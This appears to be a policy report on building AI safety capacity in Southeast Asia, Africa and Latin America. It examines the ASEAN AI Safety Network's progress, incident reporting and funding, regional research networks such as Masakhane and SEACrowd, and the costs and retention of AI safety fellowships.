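Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe, and ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it in January 2025. A Malaysian government centre then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). ASEAN's leaders adopted the network's founding declaration at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025).

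CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary and non-binding. Members are supposed to share knowledge, coordinate research and help one another develop safeguards. Civil-society groups, universities and companies can take part as partners. CADE mentions no duty to report incidents, accept a neighbour's test results or contribute funding.

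The leaders asked the digital ministers to decide how the network would run and how to fund it sustainably, and asked Malaysia to bring a formal proposal to the ministers' next meeting. These were political instructions, with no penalty for failing to carry them out.

In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (2025), ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, looked forward to the network's formal establishment by early 2026, an ambitious timetable. By December the plan included a secretariat to run operations and a governing council of senior officials to set direction, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025).

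After the ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that they had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). This settled less than planned, because the leaders had already adopted the declaration and Gobind's reported remarks did not include a funding model, staff number, budget or opening date.

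Evidence about what happened next is indirect. The digital section of ASEAN's May statement covers cybersecurity, small businesses and shared computing, but not the network. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists only the October 2025 adoption. Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed* describes an AI safety agreement from the November 2026 summit in Manila, but that agreement is a partnership with Japan.

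On this evidence, ASEAN has a declaration and a host city for the network, but no confirmed programme, publication or budget. The network may still be active, since an office could have opened in Kuala Lumpur without much publicity. But the leaders' statements welcome many developments, so they would probably have mentioned it if the network had published a test or trained a few hundred officials.

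### What else ASEAN members share

ASEAN's work on cybersecurity already includes some of the practical cooperation that a safety network would need. In October 2024, members launched a regional computer emergency response team to share information about cyber threats. The team could circulate a warning about an AI-assisted attack on banks, though in May 2026 ASEAN leaders were still welcoming progress in making it operational.

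In the same statement, they welcomed ASEAN's first shared high-performance computer, which is open to all members and has 4.2 petaflops of GPU computing power. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, reaches about one petaflop in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, but less than a tenth of that in the high-precision arithmetic that operators usually use to rate scientific computers. The facility could therefore match about four H100s if its rating is for low precision, or about sixty if it is for high precision. Four H100s could not hold the largest Llama 3.1 model, but they could run smaller open models for a shared test.

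ASEAN members can also agree on binding rules. According to Magsaysay (2026), in *Go pushes bigger Philippine role in global AI, chip race*, they signed the legally binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) at the November summit. It covers data flows, online safety, cybersecurity and cooperation on AI. The promise to cooperate on AI may require very little of members, and the agreement may still need to be ratified. For example, all members had signed an amendment to their agreement on trade in goods by May, but the leaders were still calling for its ratification.

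Southeast Asian banking associations agreed in November to advance a common baseline for AI governance and to share more information about cyber threats (Magsaysay, 2026, *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework*). Banks in different countries face many of the same fraudsters, so they have a stronger reason to cooperate than ministries that share only an interest in safe AI.

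| Arrangement | Form | State in the latest reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Network | Voluntary declaration | Host city chosen; staff and budget not announced |
| Regional emergency response team | Cooperation on cyber threats | Launched in 2024; still becoming operational in May 2026 |
| Shared computer | Facility open to all members | Established by May 2026 |
| DEFA | Binding agreement | Signed in November 2026 |
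| Banks' AI baseline | Agreement between industry bodies | Under development in November 2026 |

Singapore takes over from the Philippines as ASEAN's chair. Its stated priorities include shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). These priorities are mostly about adoption, but Singapore also has the region's most experienced testers. It could do more for the network by offering a finished test than by negotiating another declaration.

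### Africa and Latin America

The African Union (AU) started with a broad strategy instead of a safety network. Its Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, covers economic development as well as risks and is not legally binding on member states. In 2025 Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, announced an African AI Council to coordinate work across the continent.

Segun and colleagues cite a May 2025 article in which Joanna Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo called for an AI safety task force under that council. A task force could start sooner than the proposed African institute because its members could keep their jobs in national agencies. The task force was still a proposal in August 2025, when Africa's governments had a strategy for AI safety and several good ideas for what to build, but no regional body dedicated to it.

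Binding African rules on AI would take longer. African Union members adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, after fifteen states had ratified it. An AI convention adopted now and ratified at the same speed would take effect in about 2035.

Latin American and Caribbean governments have also relied on declarations. They adopted one on ethical AI in Santiago in October 2023 and another, with a roadmap, in Montevideo a year later. Neither is a treaty, and declarations are poor evidence of what governments did afterwards.

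Latin America could save more than ASEAN by sharing tests, because it has fewer main languages. Peru could use a Chilean test of a Spanish-language benefits assistant without translating it, after changing the legal details and some of the vocabulary. Peru would still need its own test in Quechua.

### Should members have to report incidents?

Suppose a company sells the same medical chatbot to hospitals in Malaysia and Brunei, and a Malaysian nurse finds that it gives the wrong dose in Malay. If Malaysia's health ministry keeps the report to itself, hospitals in Brunei will go on using the faulty product.

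A voluntary scheme gives a ministry little reason to share incident reports. A country that reports twelve incidents looks more dangerous than one that reports none, even if the only difference is that it reports more honestly. Governments have a further reason to withhold reports when the faulty system is their own.

Member states would probably not agree to a broad duty to report, but they might accept a narrow one. When an AI product causes serious harm and is also on sale in another member state, the national authority could be required to notify its counterpart there within 72 hours. The notice would identify the product, version, language and fault, and leave out personal data. Excluding personal data would avoid many legal problems. In their November declaration on AI for small firms, ASEAN's leaders made cross-border data sharing subject to each member's own laws, according to Asianet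 Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*.

Incident reporting has some political support. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, named evaluation and incident reporting as areas where countries could find common ground (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Banking would be a sensible place to start. The banks plan to hold workshops on scams and fraud only twice a year, but a scam that uses cloned voices can spread in days, so they also need a way to send urgent alerts.

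### Would Viet Nam accept a Malaysian test?

ASEAN's mutual recognition arrangement on car parts is a model for how countries could treat each other's AI safety tests. An importing country accepts the exporting country's test certificate and does not repeat the test. A company that wanted to sell a chatbot in eleven countries would clearly benefit from the same treatment.

AI products are harder to certify than brakes because a supplier can change the model at any time. A certificate would have to name the model version, its standing instructions and the languages tested, and it would lapse when any of them changed. Language matters even for security tests, as the agents' mistakes in Telugu showed, so a regulator in Hanoi would be unwise to rely on a test done in Malay.

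Viet Nam could accept Malaysia's method and technical records, then run the same questions in Vietnamese. At the wages assumed earlier, checking 400 answers would cost about $100, so a full exemption from local testing would save very little. Viet Nam would also need the right to reject a result when its own check gave a different one, because otherwise companies could take every product to the most lenient laboratory in the region.

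All this requires an agreed test, which ASEAN does not yet seem to have. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common global testing standards, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). ASEAN's eleven members could first try to agree on a standard for testing health chatbots.

### Who pays?

A coordinating secretariat of ten people, at $40,000 each, would cost about $400,000 a year, or about $36,000 for each of ASEAN's 11 members. The members already fund ASEAN's main secretariat in equal shares. This is simple, but it keeps budgets low because Timor-Leste pays as much as Indonesia, whose economy is several hundred times larger. Equal shares should still be affordable for a secretariat this small.

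National agencies would bear the larger cost. If each of the eleven members assigned one official to the network full-time, the posts would cost $440,000, more than the secretariat. Without those officials, the secretariat would have nobody to send tests or incident reports to. A funding plan that covers only the Kuala Lumpur office would therefore leave out more than half the cost.

Malaysia could pay for the secretariat alone for the first year or two, so that it could open before there is a regional budget. After that, members should probably contribute something, because a network that depends on one finance ministry can lose its staff if that ministry cuts its funding once. Small, reliable contributions over ten years would be more useful than a large two-year grant.

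### Partners from outside the region

China, Japan and the United States have all offered ASEAN cooperation on AI. *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative* (Anuar, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Kao welcomed the launch of a China-ASEAN AI Centre, which aims to support responsible use of AI in the region. He also praised the China-ASEAN Digital Academy, which offers training to small businesses. In November 2026 Malaysia asked to work more closely with China on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (The Star, 2026).

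Japan has made more specific offers. In January 2026, the digital ministers of Japan and ASEAN adopted a joint statement that recognises ASEAN's own guides on AI governance (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). The two sides plan to cooperate on data centres, training and legal measures against misuse, according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative*. Japan and Cambodia also agreed to work together on a Khmer language model. The Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam reports that on 17 November 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a further partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security (*ASEAN*, 2026).

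Outside money could help a poor region start its network years earlier. ASEAN has tried this in cybersecurity, through a joint centre with Japan that trains officials. ASEAN leaders praised the centre's work in May. Outside partners may also be able to reach AI companies that would ignore a small ministry.

Relying on foreign support risks a conflict of interest. A centre that depends on Chinese or American support may hesitate to publish a bad result about a model from that country. Japan has fewer leading AI developers to protect, which makes it a somewhat safer partner for testing, though it too has products to sell. Yoshimasa Hayashi, the Japanese minister who attended the January meeting to offer Japan's help, said many of the ministers there wanted to avoid "excessive reliance on foreign systems".

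A partner's priorities can also change. In October 2024, ASEAN and the United States issued a joint statement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (ASEAN, 2024). Two years later, at a special summit in Manila, President Trump promised to keep America's lead in what he calls super intelligence. The two sides did agree on principles against online scams, so the relationship still has practical uses, but a regional testing programme that relied on American interest in AI safety might have needed a new sponsor.

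ASEAN can accept help from all three if it keeps control of its tests. Partners could pay for training, translation and computing time, and members could write the questions, hold the answer keys and publish the results without asking permission. No partner should fund tests of its own companies' products. Because three partners are offering help, ASEAN is better placed than most regions to insist on these terms, but it first needs a secretariat with someone to negotiate them.

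## What do regional research networks contribute?

A regional research network is a lasting collaboration between universities, institutes or civil-society groups in several countries. It can give governments test data in local languages, field evidence of harm, and advice on laws or strategies, and it can help local researchers get onto international bodies. For example, a clinic in Phnom Penh that wants to check a health chatbot needs questions in Khmer, people who can judge the answers, and some idea of what has gone wrong in other clinics. Researchers in the region may already have some of these, while a new ASEAN secretariat in Kuala Lumpur would start with none.

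So far the networks have been most successful with language data and with seats on international bodies. Much of their field evidence of harm is still in preparation, and it is hard to trace any government decision to their advice.

### Test data from Masakhane and SEACrowd

Masakhane began in 2019 as a volunteer group that wanted translation software to work in African languages. It now has a research foundation in Kilifi, Kenya, and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which gives grants to other teams. Its researchers built AfroBench, and Azime and colleagues sorted African languages by how ready they are for safety tests.

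Masakhane, a former volunteer group, now receives millions of dollars in funding. In September 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $4,998,785 over 40 months, or about $1.5 million a year, according to its *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). IT-Online reports another $3 million from Google. In January 2026 Masakhane's languages hub asked teams to build datasets in 50 languages, with backing from the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm, and British and Canadian development agencies, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026).

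A second programme, LINGUA Africa, received more than 800 applications from 64 countries. The hub chose 26 of them, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). Microsoft, one of the funders, says the winning projects cover more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages. Grants range from $50,000 to $250,000, so the 26 grants total between $1.3 million and $6.5 million.

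LINGUA Africa funds datasets, models and tools, and practical applications, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement of Successful Applicants*. None of these three categories is specifically for safety. A team could propose a safety benchmark under models and tools, but no team is required to. A new Luganda dataset may therefore help a company build a chatbot well before it helps anyone check whether a chatbot is safe.

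Local researchers also know when a language label hides differences in how people speak. Chenai Chair, who directs the languages hub, told the Delhi meeting in February 2026 that Kiswahili now has many datasets, but that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak it very differently, according to Digital Watch. In Nairobi many people use Sheng, a mixture of Kiswahili, English and other languages. A bank that tested its chatbot only in standard Kiswahili could miss failures that its younger customers would quickly encounter.

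In Southeast Asia, a volunteer network called SEACrowd has collected and standardised language datasets that were scattered across many earlier projects. Contributors earn points towards co-authorship of the resulting papers. In 2024 the group reported that it had data in nearly 1,000 of the region's languages and had tested models in 36 of them, on 13 kinds of task. The small share of languages tested suggests that much of the data is too limited for a proper test.

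SEACrowd and AfroBench mostly measure whether a model can use a language, which a safety tester needs to know before interpreting a refusal. ASEAN's safety network could start from SEACrowd's collection without waiting for its own budget. The network would then have to add safety questions and find people to judge the answers.

### Field evidence of harm

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town on 28 September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. Jonathan Shock of the university and Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, lead the hub. It is part of AI for Development (AI4D), a programme that Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign Office fund together. The hub is the twelfth AI4D laboratory at African public universities and the first dedicated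 to policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*.

Much of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security's programme is still at the planning stage. *About the Hub* lists courses, quarterly hackathons and workshops on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It also lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student, and mentions platforms where communities could report harm.

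The hub's main research so far concerns harm to women and girls. Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and use what they hear to build a classification and a register of harms, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026). The register was still under development when the report came out. By showing what kinds of harm occur, it could partly address Orembo's complaint that nobody measures deployment harms in Africa. But it can't show how common those harms are, because the participating organisations are not a random sample.

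The Global Center added questions about AI to the South African Social Attitudes Survey, which interviewed a nationally representative sample of 3,095 people aged 16 and over. About two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. This is a problem for incident-reporting schemes, because people who don't know what AI is are unlikely to report that it harmed them. The Center hopes to repeat the study in other African countries. It could then measure how common such harms are by asking people whether an automated decision or a faked voice had cost them money, without using the term "AI".

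The hub's public description does not give its budget, but two other IDRC grants suggest its scale. IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* lists 1,977,900 Canadian dollars over 48 months. IDRC's *African Growth and AI Network* lists 1,697,000 Canadian dollars, also over 48 months, for a project at the University of Cape Town. These grants come to between 424,000 and 494,000 Canadian dollars a year, or very roughly US$300,000 to US$360,000. At the US$40,000 per post assumed earlier, a grant of that size would pay for seven to nine posts and leave little for anything else.

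### From research to policy

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI started in Delhi on 20 February 2026, although the title of the launch event used the name Global South AI Safety Research Network. Its five founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the International Innovation Corps. The 15 members include Masakhane's languages hub, the Latin American digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute, and some American organisations, such as Cognizant's AI laboratory.

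The founders announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms
- guidelines for public purchasing
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on jobs
- tests of AI tools for doctors and other health workers

It is unclear who will fund this work, though Abhishek Singh promised "all necessary support" from the IndiaAI Mission. The network has since sent a submission to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), it has also begun work on a Global South AI Safety Report, which it hopes to publish before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland.

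One research finding seems to have influenced a policy decision in India. Researchers in several networks had found that developers test their models mostly in English. At the Delhi summit, AI companies signed up to the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, promising to share data on how people use their models and to work on multilingual benchmarks. Singh gave the same finding as a reason for both the commitments and the new network.

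The link is plausible but weak as evidence for any one network. The Global South network cannot have produced the commitments, because the companies made them the day before it launched. Singh said the two sets of conversations ran side by side, and that a colleague called Kalika led the work on the commitments. She is probably Kalika Bali, who now co-chairs the network's safety report. If so, someone who worked on both brought the finding to the commitments, and nobody needed a published study to persuade a minister. Indian officials could also have noticed the problem themselves. The commitments are also voluntary, and India may not be able to enforce them.

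In Africa the documented links are weaker still. The Global Center on AI Governance reports that more than 30 publications cited its Global Index on Responsible AI in 2025/26. It names two governments that cited the index, New Zealand and Australia, both from rich countries. Citations also don't show that anyone changed a decision. The Center mostly lists courses and meetings as evidence of its influence on policy, and doesn't name a law or purchasing rule that resulted from its research.

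Some researchers advise governments more directly, as Orembo does on Kenya's AI policy committee. AI4D lists CA$1,247,800 for a policy research centre at her organisation, Research ICT Africa, under an earlier phase of the programme funded by Sweden and Canada. Her seat lets her bring research directly to the committee, but outsiders cannot see what the committee accepted until Kenya publishes the final text.

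The Global Center also runs the secretariat of the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, which brings together officials from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. The network held a closed meeting on regulation and safety at the Delhi summit and later published a discussion document. Having officials as members should make research easier to use, since they can say in advance what they need.

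The Global South network's planned purchasing guidelines are its best chance of a clear result. A health ministry could adopt them without a new law, and its tender documents would show whether it had. If suppliers had to pass the network's test in Khmer or Luganda to win a contract, it would be easy to prove that the research had influenced policy.

### Seats on international bodies

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 people to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel*, three of them lead AI4D laboratories: Tegawendé Bissyandé in Burkina Faso, Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate in South Africa. These appointments are the clearest of the four contributions because they are public and the panel will advise governments worldwide.

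It is harder to know how much the laboratories helped. IDRC is describing its own grantees, and all three might have had strong enough records to win a seat without its money. Bissyandé, for instance, is also chief scientist at a research centre in Luxembourg. But a laboratory gives a researcher colleagues, results and visibility. Bissyandé described his appointment as recognition of a community of researchers, students and partners.

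The Global Center counts 16 appointments of its staff to advisory bodies and academic posts in 2025/26. Adams advises a UN Development Programme project on trust and safety, and Mark Gaffley joined a UN roundtable on AI in security and defence. Some of the academic posts are in rich countries. Adams became executive director of a research centre at the University of Cambridge in January 2026, and Fola Adeleke, the Center's executive director, took a post at a Canadian university in 2025. Both still lead the Center, but they now also work for other institutions.

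The same people and organisations also appear in several networks. Marivate is on the UN panel, runs an AI4D laboratory and co-chairs the Global South safety report. The Global Center co-leads the Cape Town hub, helped to found the Global South network and works on gender-related harms in both. This overlap makes it easier to share results, but a minister who hears the same warning from two networks should check whether both got it from the same study.

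Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre at IIT Madras, raised a related worry at the Delhi launch about the new AI safety networks starting in Africa, in China and through the UN. He wanted them to work together on problems that cross borders. Otherwise, a small research team could spend much of its year attending other networks' meetings.

### Who chooses the questions?

The main criticism of these networks is that foreign funders decide what they study, and the African evidence gives this some support. IDRC and the British Foreign Office fund all three of the Global Center's largest projects: the index, an observatory on responsible AI and the Cape Town hub. One of the 25 people who wrote the African agenda with Segun and colleagues works at IDRC. The agenda called for more work on AI safety in Africa, and within about two months IDRC was helping to pay for the hub, which two other co-authors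 lead.

African researchers may instead have persuaded a funder to support what they already wanted to do. Much of the paper is about surveillance, dependence on foreign technology and lost jobs, which are not the usual priorities of Britain's AI Security Institute. If the British funder had dictated the content, the paper would probably have put more weight on testing frontier models.

The organisers of LINGUA Africa set three broad categories, applicants proposed the languages and problems, and Masakhane's hub picked the winners. Since the hub rejected about 97 per cent of applications, the selection panel probably shaped the results more than the people who wrote the categories. According to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026), cloud credits from Microsoft and Google can reach $400,000, compared with a maximum grant of $250,000. A project that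 received both maximums would get more than 60 per cent of its support in credits it could spend only with those two companies. Short-term credits also make a test hard to repeat later.

Officials in the region also influence the agenda. At the Delhi launch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, suggested that the network publish a Global South AI Safety Report. Three months later, the network announced a report with that title. The founders may already have been planning it, but Thigo's suggestion is at least a sign that the idea did not come only from a donor.

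Commissions from technology companies are a bigger problem than aid. In 2025 Google commissioned the Global Center to write a training toolkit and a handbook for African data-protection authorities, covering AI accountability, impact assessments and dispute resolution. Those authorities may have to investigate Google. Meta commissioned a separate report on how countries in Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye could align their AI rules. Even careful researchers might give less space to a legal power that their client dislikes, and a reader would have no way to notice what was missing. An authority that uses the Google handbook should first have it checked by a lawyer with no company funding.

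### Will the work outlast the grant?

| Source of money | Example | Amount | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development agency | IDRC, for a responsible-AI laboratory | CA$1,977,900 over 48 months | The donor country cuts its aid budget |
| Philanthropy | Gates Foundation, for Masakhane | $4,998,785 over 40 months | The foundation changes its priorities |
| Technology company | Google, for Masakhane | $3 million | The network may need to criticise its sponsor |
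| Domestic government | South Africa's science department, for the Global Center | Not stated | The network may need to criticise the government |

The largest grants last three or four years, which is long enough to train a doctoral student or build a good dataset, and AI4D has continued as its partners changed from Sweden and Canada to Britain and Canada. Dependence on one or two agencies is a greater danger than the length of the grants. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. If the cuts reached AI4D, the Global Center could lose money for its three largest projects at once.

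When a grant ends, the damage depends on what it paid for. Keeping a published dataset online costs very little, so Masakhane's language data would survive a change of funder. But a register of harms becomes useless within a few months if nobody reads the new reports. Safety tests also go out of date. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told the Delhi meeting that developers need to run evaluations continually because a system's behaviour can change after release.

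Domestic money is therefore most useful for this routine work. Employing one person to maintain a register would cost a government about $40,000 a year, which most finance ministries could afford, but the work is too routine to interest many foundations. The government should not be the only funder, though. A network that relied entirely on the interior ministry would struggle to publish a report on police facial recognition, and a foreign grant may give local researchers more freedom than a domestic one for that kind of study.

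## Do fellowships build expertise that stays in the region?

An AI safety fellowship pays a student or early-career researcher to spend a few months on a project with an experienced mentor. Charities have funded such programmes in Nairobi, Cape Town, Buenos Aires and Manila, partly to build a local pool of specialists. The programmes find capable people, but there is very little evidence on where those people end up. Most organisers don't count leaving the region as a failure. When they describe what their alumni did next, they mostly name employers and programmes in Europe or North America.

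### From application to job

WhiteBox Research, a small group in Manila, ran a five-month part-time fellowship in 2024 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. According to progress reports by co-founder Brian Tan, applicants solved visual puzzles and wrote essays, then worked on coding problems that were tricky even with GPT-4's help, and finally had an interview. Of 53 applicants, 13 got in. They trained for two months, mostly in eight-hour Saturday sessions, and ten went on to three months of research, according to the group's funding request on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to support. Three outside researchers agreed to be mentors. Fellows who finished received 10,000 pesos, or about $178.

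The stipend affects who can take part. A $178 stipend may suit a student who lives with parents, but an engineer with rent to pay would need far more. The Manila fellows were 21 on average. The mentor corrects mistakes that a beginner would not notice and can later write a recommendation, and the project gives employers a piece of work to judge.

After the fellowship, a fellow needs a job or a doctoral place, which the programme usually can't supply. To find one locally, she needs an employer or university that wants the work and has a salaried vacancy and a supervisor who knows the subject. For example, a Ugandan who has learned to test chatbots needs a bank, regulator or university in Kampala that will pay for tests, and she needs access to models for years. Otherwise her best offer will probably come from abroad, or from a local company that wants her for something else.

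### Nairobi and Cape Town

The ILINA Program recruits undergraduates and recent graduates from across Africa. In 2024 it paid each fellow $3,500 and offered a summer seminar, in Nairobi or online, followed by a three-month research project of at least 20 hours a week. Projects could also deal with pandemics or animal welfare. The 2026 fellowship has governance and technical tracks, according to the listing *Junior Research Fellowship*. Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote the 2024 warning about highly capable AI, has been raising money through Manifund to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere. The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal, an amount that would cover six stipends and some conference travel.

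What a fellow studies may affect where she can use her expertise. The ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas. One is turning test results and African data into advice for African policymakers, and another is identifying harms in the Global South that would not occur without frontier AI. A fellow who has done either has an advantage in Nairobi that she would partly lose in London. Other areas, such as whistleblower protection or legal liability for AI agents, are as useful to a British institute as to a Kenyan one.

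ILINA says its alumni have gone on to programmes such as the research fellowship at GovAI, a British institute, but gives no numbers.

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town had better funding and a more international group. During the three-month program, which ended in April 2026, fellows studied how AI agents and people can work together and how to stop agents from colluding. About one applicant in a hundred got in, and the ten fellows had mentors from institutions such as Google DeepMind and MIT, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. One fellow designed a benchmark to test whether an agent can identify when it may share private information. Two others built a tool to examine whether agents can faithfully represent people's views in a debate.

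The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Six of these countries are outside Africa, so at most four fellows came from Africa. The organisers intended a mixed group. In their appeal on Manifund, they said they wanted to make Cape Town an international centre for the field and to offer a place to researchers who face strict visa rules elsewhere. But most of the fellows would have to settle in a foreign country for their expertise to stay in Africa.

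The same appeal put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow. The stipend accounted for 46 per cent, or about $9,400, which is consistent with the $3,000 a month advertised in the UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025). Accommodation accounted for 10 per cent, research managers 9 per cent and compute only 2 per cent, though the cloud company Lambda also supplied GPU time. These figures come from a fundraising budget, so the final cost may differ.

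More than 1,000 people applied. That may not reflect demand for AI safety training, since $3,000 a month and free flights would attract applicants to almost any subject.

### Buenos Aires, Manila and placements abroad

AISAR, a programme at the University of Buenos Aires, pays students $600 a month to do research for 20 hours a week over six months, according to *Our Programs* by the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), the community behind the programme. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a grant of $77,000. The first round, in late 2025, had six scholars. If the grant paid for that round alone, it came to about $12,800 per scholar, including a $3,600 stipend. The next round has 15 places.

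In Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, BAISH says it helped at least five of its members, including its own directors, into full-time AI safety jobs, and 20 into outside fellowships or courses. These figures cover a community of more than 250 people, not the six scholars. Eight of the 20 went to ML4Good, a short training camp. The employers BAISH names are Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research, all foreign organisations, though some of these people may work from Buenos Aires. BAISH says it aims to place people "locally or abroad".

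BAISH, the Buenos Aires group, has a respectable list of publications for its age. It lists seven works from 2025 by people connected to it: three hackathon projects, a master's thesis, two preprints and a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. BAISH does not say which of these came out of AISAR.

A charitable fund granted WhiteBox, in Manila, $93,200 towards a second group of fellows. If the group had included the 12 people WhiteBox hoped to train, the grant would have come to about $7,800 each. The Buenos Aires and Manila programmes cost less than Cape Town's partly because they recruit people who already live in the city, which saves on flights and rent. People with family and friends nearby are also probably more likely to stay.

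Impact Academy takes the opposite approach and sends people where the jobs are. Its *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* offered scientists and engineers from anywhere in the world full-time, in-person placements of three to six months, with possible full-time work afterwards. Its partners include a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Canada's Mila institute and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to andpurpose.world's *Call for Grant Applications*. A fellow from Lagos who does well there may get a permanent job in Berkeley or London. That would be good for her and the field, but Nigeria would benefit only if she came back or helped from a distance.

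| Programme | Applicants | Fellows | Payment to each fellow | What organisers report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA, Africa | Not stated | Not stated | $3,500 in 2024; $12,000 proposed | Alumni in other fellowships, no numbers |
| Cape Town, 2026 | Over 1,000 | 10 | About $9,000 | Research posters; no later jobs yet |
| AISAR, Buenos Aires, 2025 | Not stated | 6 | $3,600 | Not separated from the wider community |
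| WhiteBox, Manila, 2024 | 53 | 13 | About $178 | Five invited to do research with Apart |
| Impact Academy | Not stated | Not stated | Fully funded placement | Possible full-time work with the host |

### Who has checked?

Nearly everything in the table comes from people who were raising money or marking the end of a programme. The closest thing to an outside evaluation, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers other fellowships. It draws on 647 profiles from nine programmes, most of them run from Britain or the United States. About 80 per cent of the alumni still worked in AI safety, and 11 per cent had gone on to another fellowship.

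The 80 per cent figure is probably too high, because Clay used LinkedIn profiles that mention the fellowship, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. The data also include people who were still on a fellowship. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and calls the result directional. The analysis does not report where the alumni live, so it can't show how many left their home region, and Clay does not say how many would have entered the field without the fellowship.

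Condor Camp, a much shorter programme for students in Brazil and later South Africa, did survey its participants afterwards, one group after six months and another after twelve, and 70 per cent replied. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*, 4 per cent of participants held AI safety positions, one as a research assistant at GovAI, and 25 per cent were organising local AI safety communities. A week-long camp can't be expected to produce many researchers, but the gap between the two figures suggests that people who stay interested find it much easier to organise a local group than to find a job in the field.

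### What does it cost if some of them leave?

As an illustration, suppose each of the ten Cape Town fellows cost $20,500, or $205,000 in all. If half of them are working on AI safety in Africa two years later, the programme will have spent $41,000 for each person who stayed. If only a fifth are, it will have spent $102,500 for each. Nobody can know the real figure before April 2028. The 50 per cent case is rather optimistic, because at most four of the fellows are African, so at least one of the others would have to settle in Africa.

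A fairer calculation leaves out people who would have done the same work without the fellowship. Suppose that is true of one of the fellows who stay.

| Still working in the region after two years | Cost per person | Cost per person added by the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | $41,000 | $51,250 |
| 2 of 10 | $102,500 | $205,000 |

Knowing how many fellows stayed in the region isn't enough to judge whether the money was well spent, especially when the number is small. If two stayed but one would have done so without the fellowship, the program spent twice as much for each person it retained as it would have if both had stayed because of it.

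At the $40,000 a year assumed earlier for a public-sector evaluator, $205,000 could instead pay for one post for about five years. A funder could also split the money between five fellowships and a two-and-a-half-year post for one of the fellows. The Cape Town organisers might object to the smaller group, because when they had money for only six fellows, they said that was too few for people to learn from one another and wanted 12 to 15. I still suspect this split would leave more expertise in Cape Town than ten fellowships alone.

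### Would they have succeeded anyway?

A programme that accepts one applicant in a hundred should have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Cape Town's applicants included people who had already published at leading conferences, and the Manila group included a medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics.

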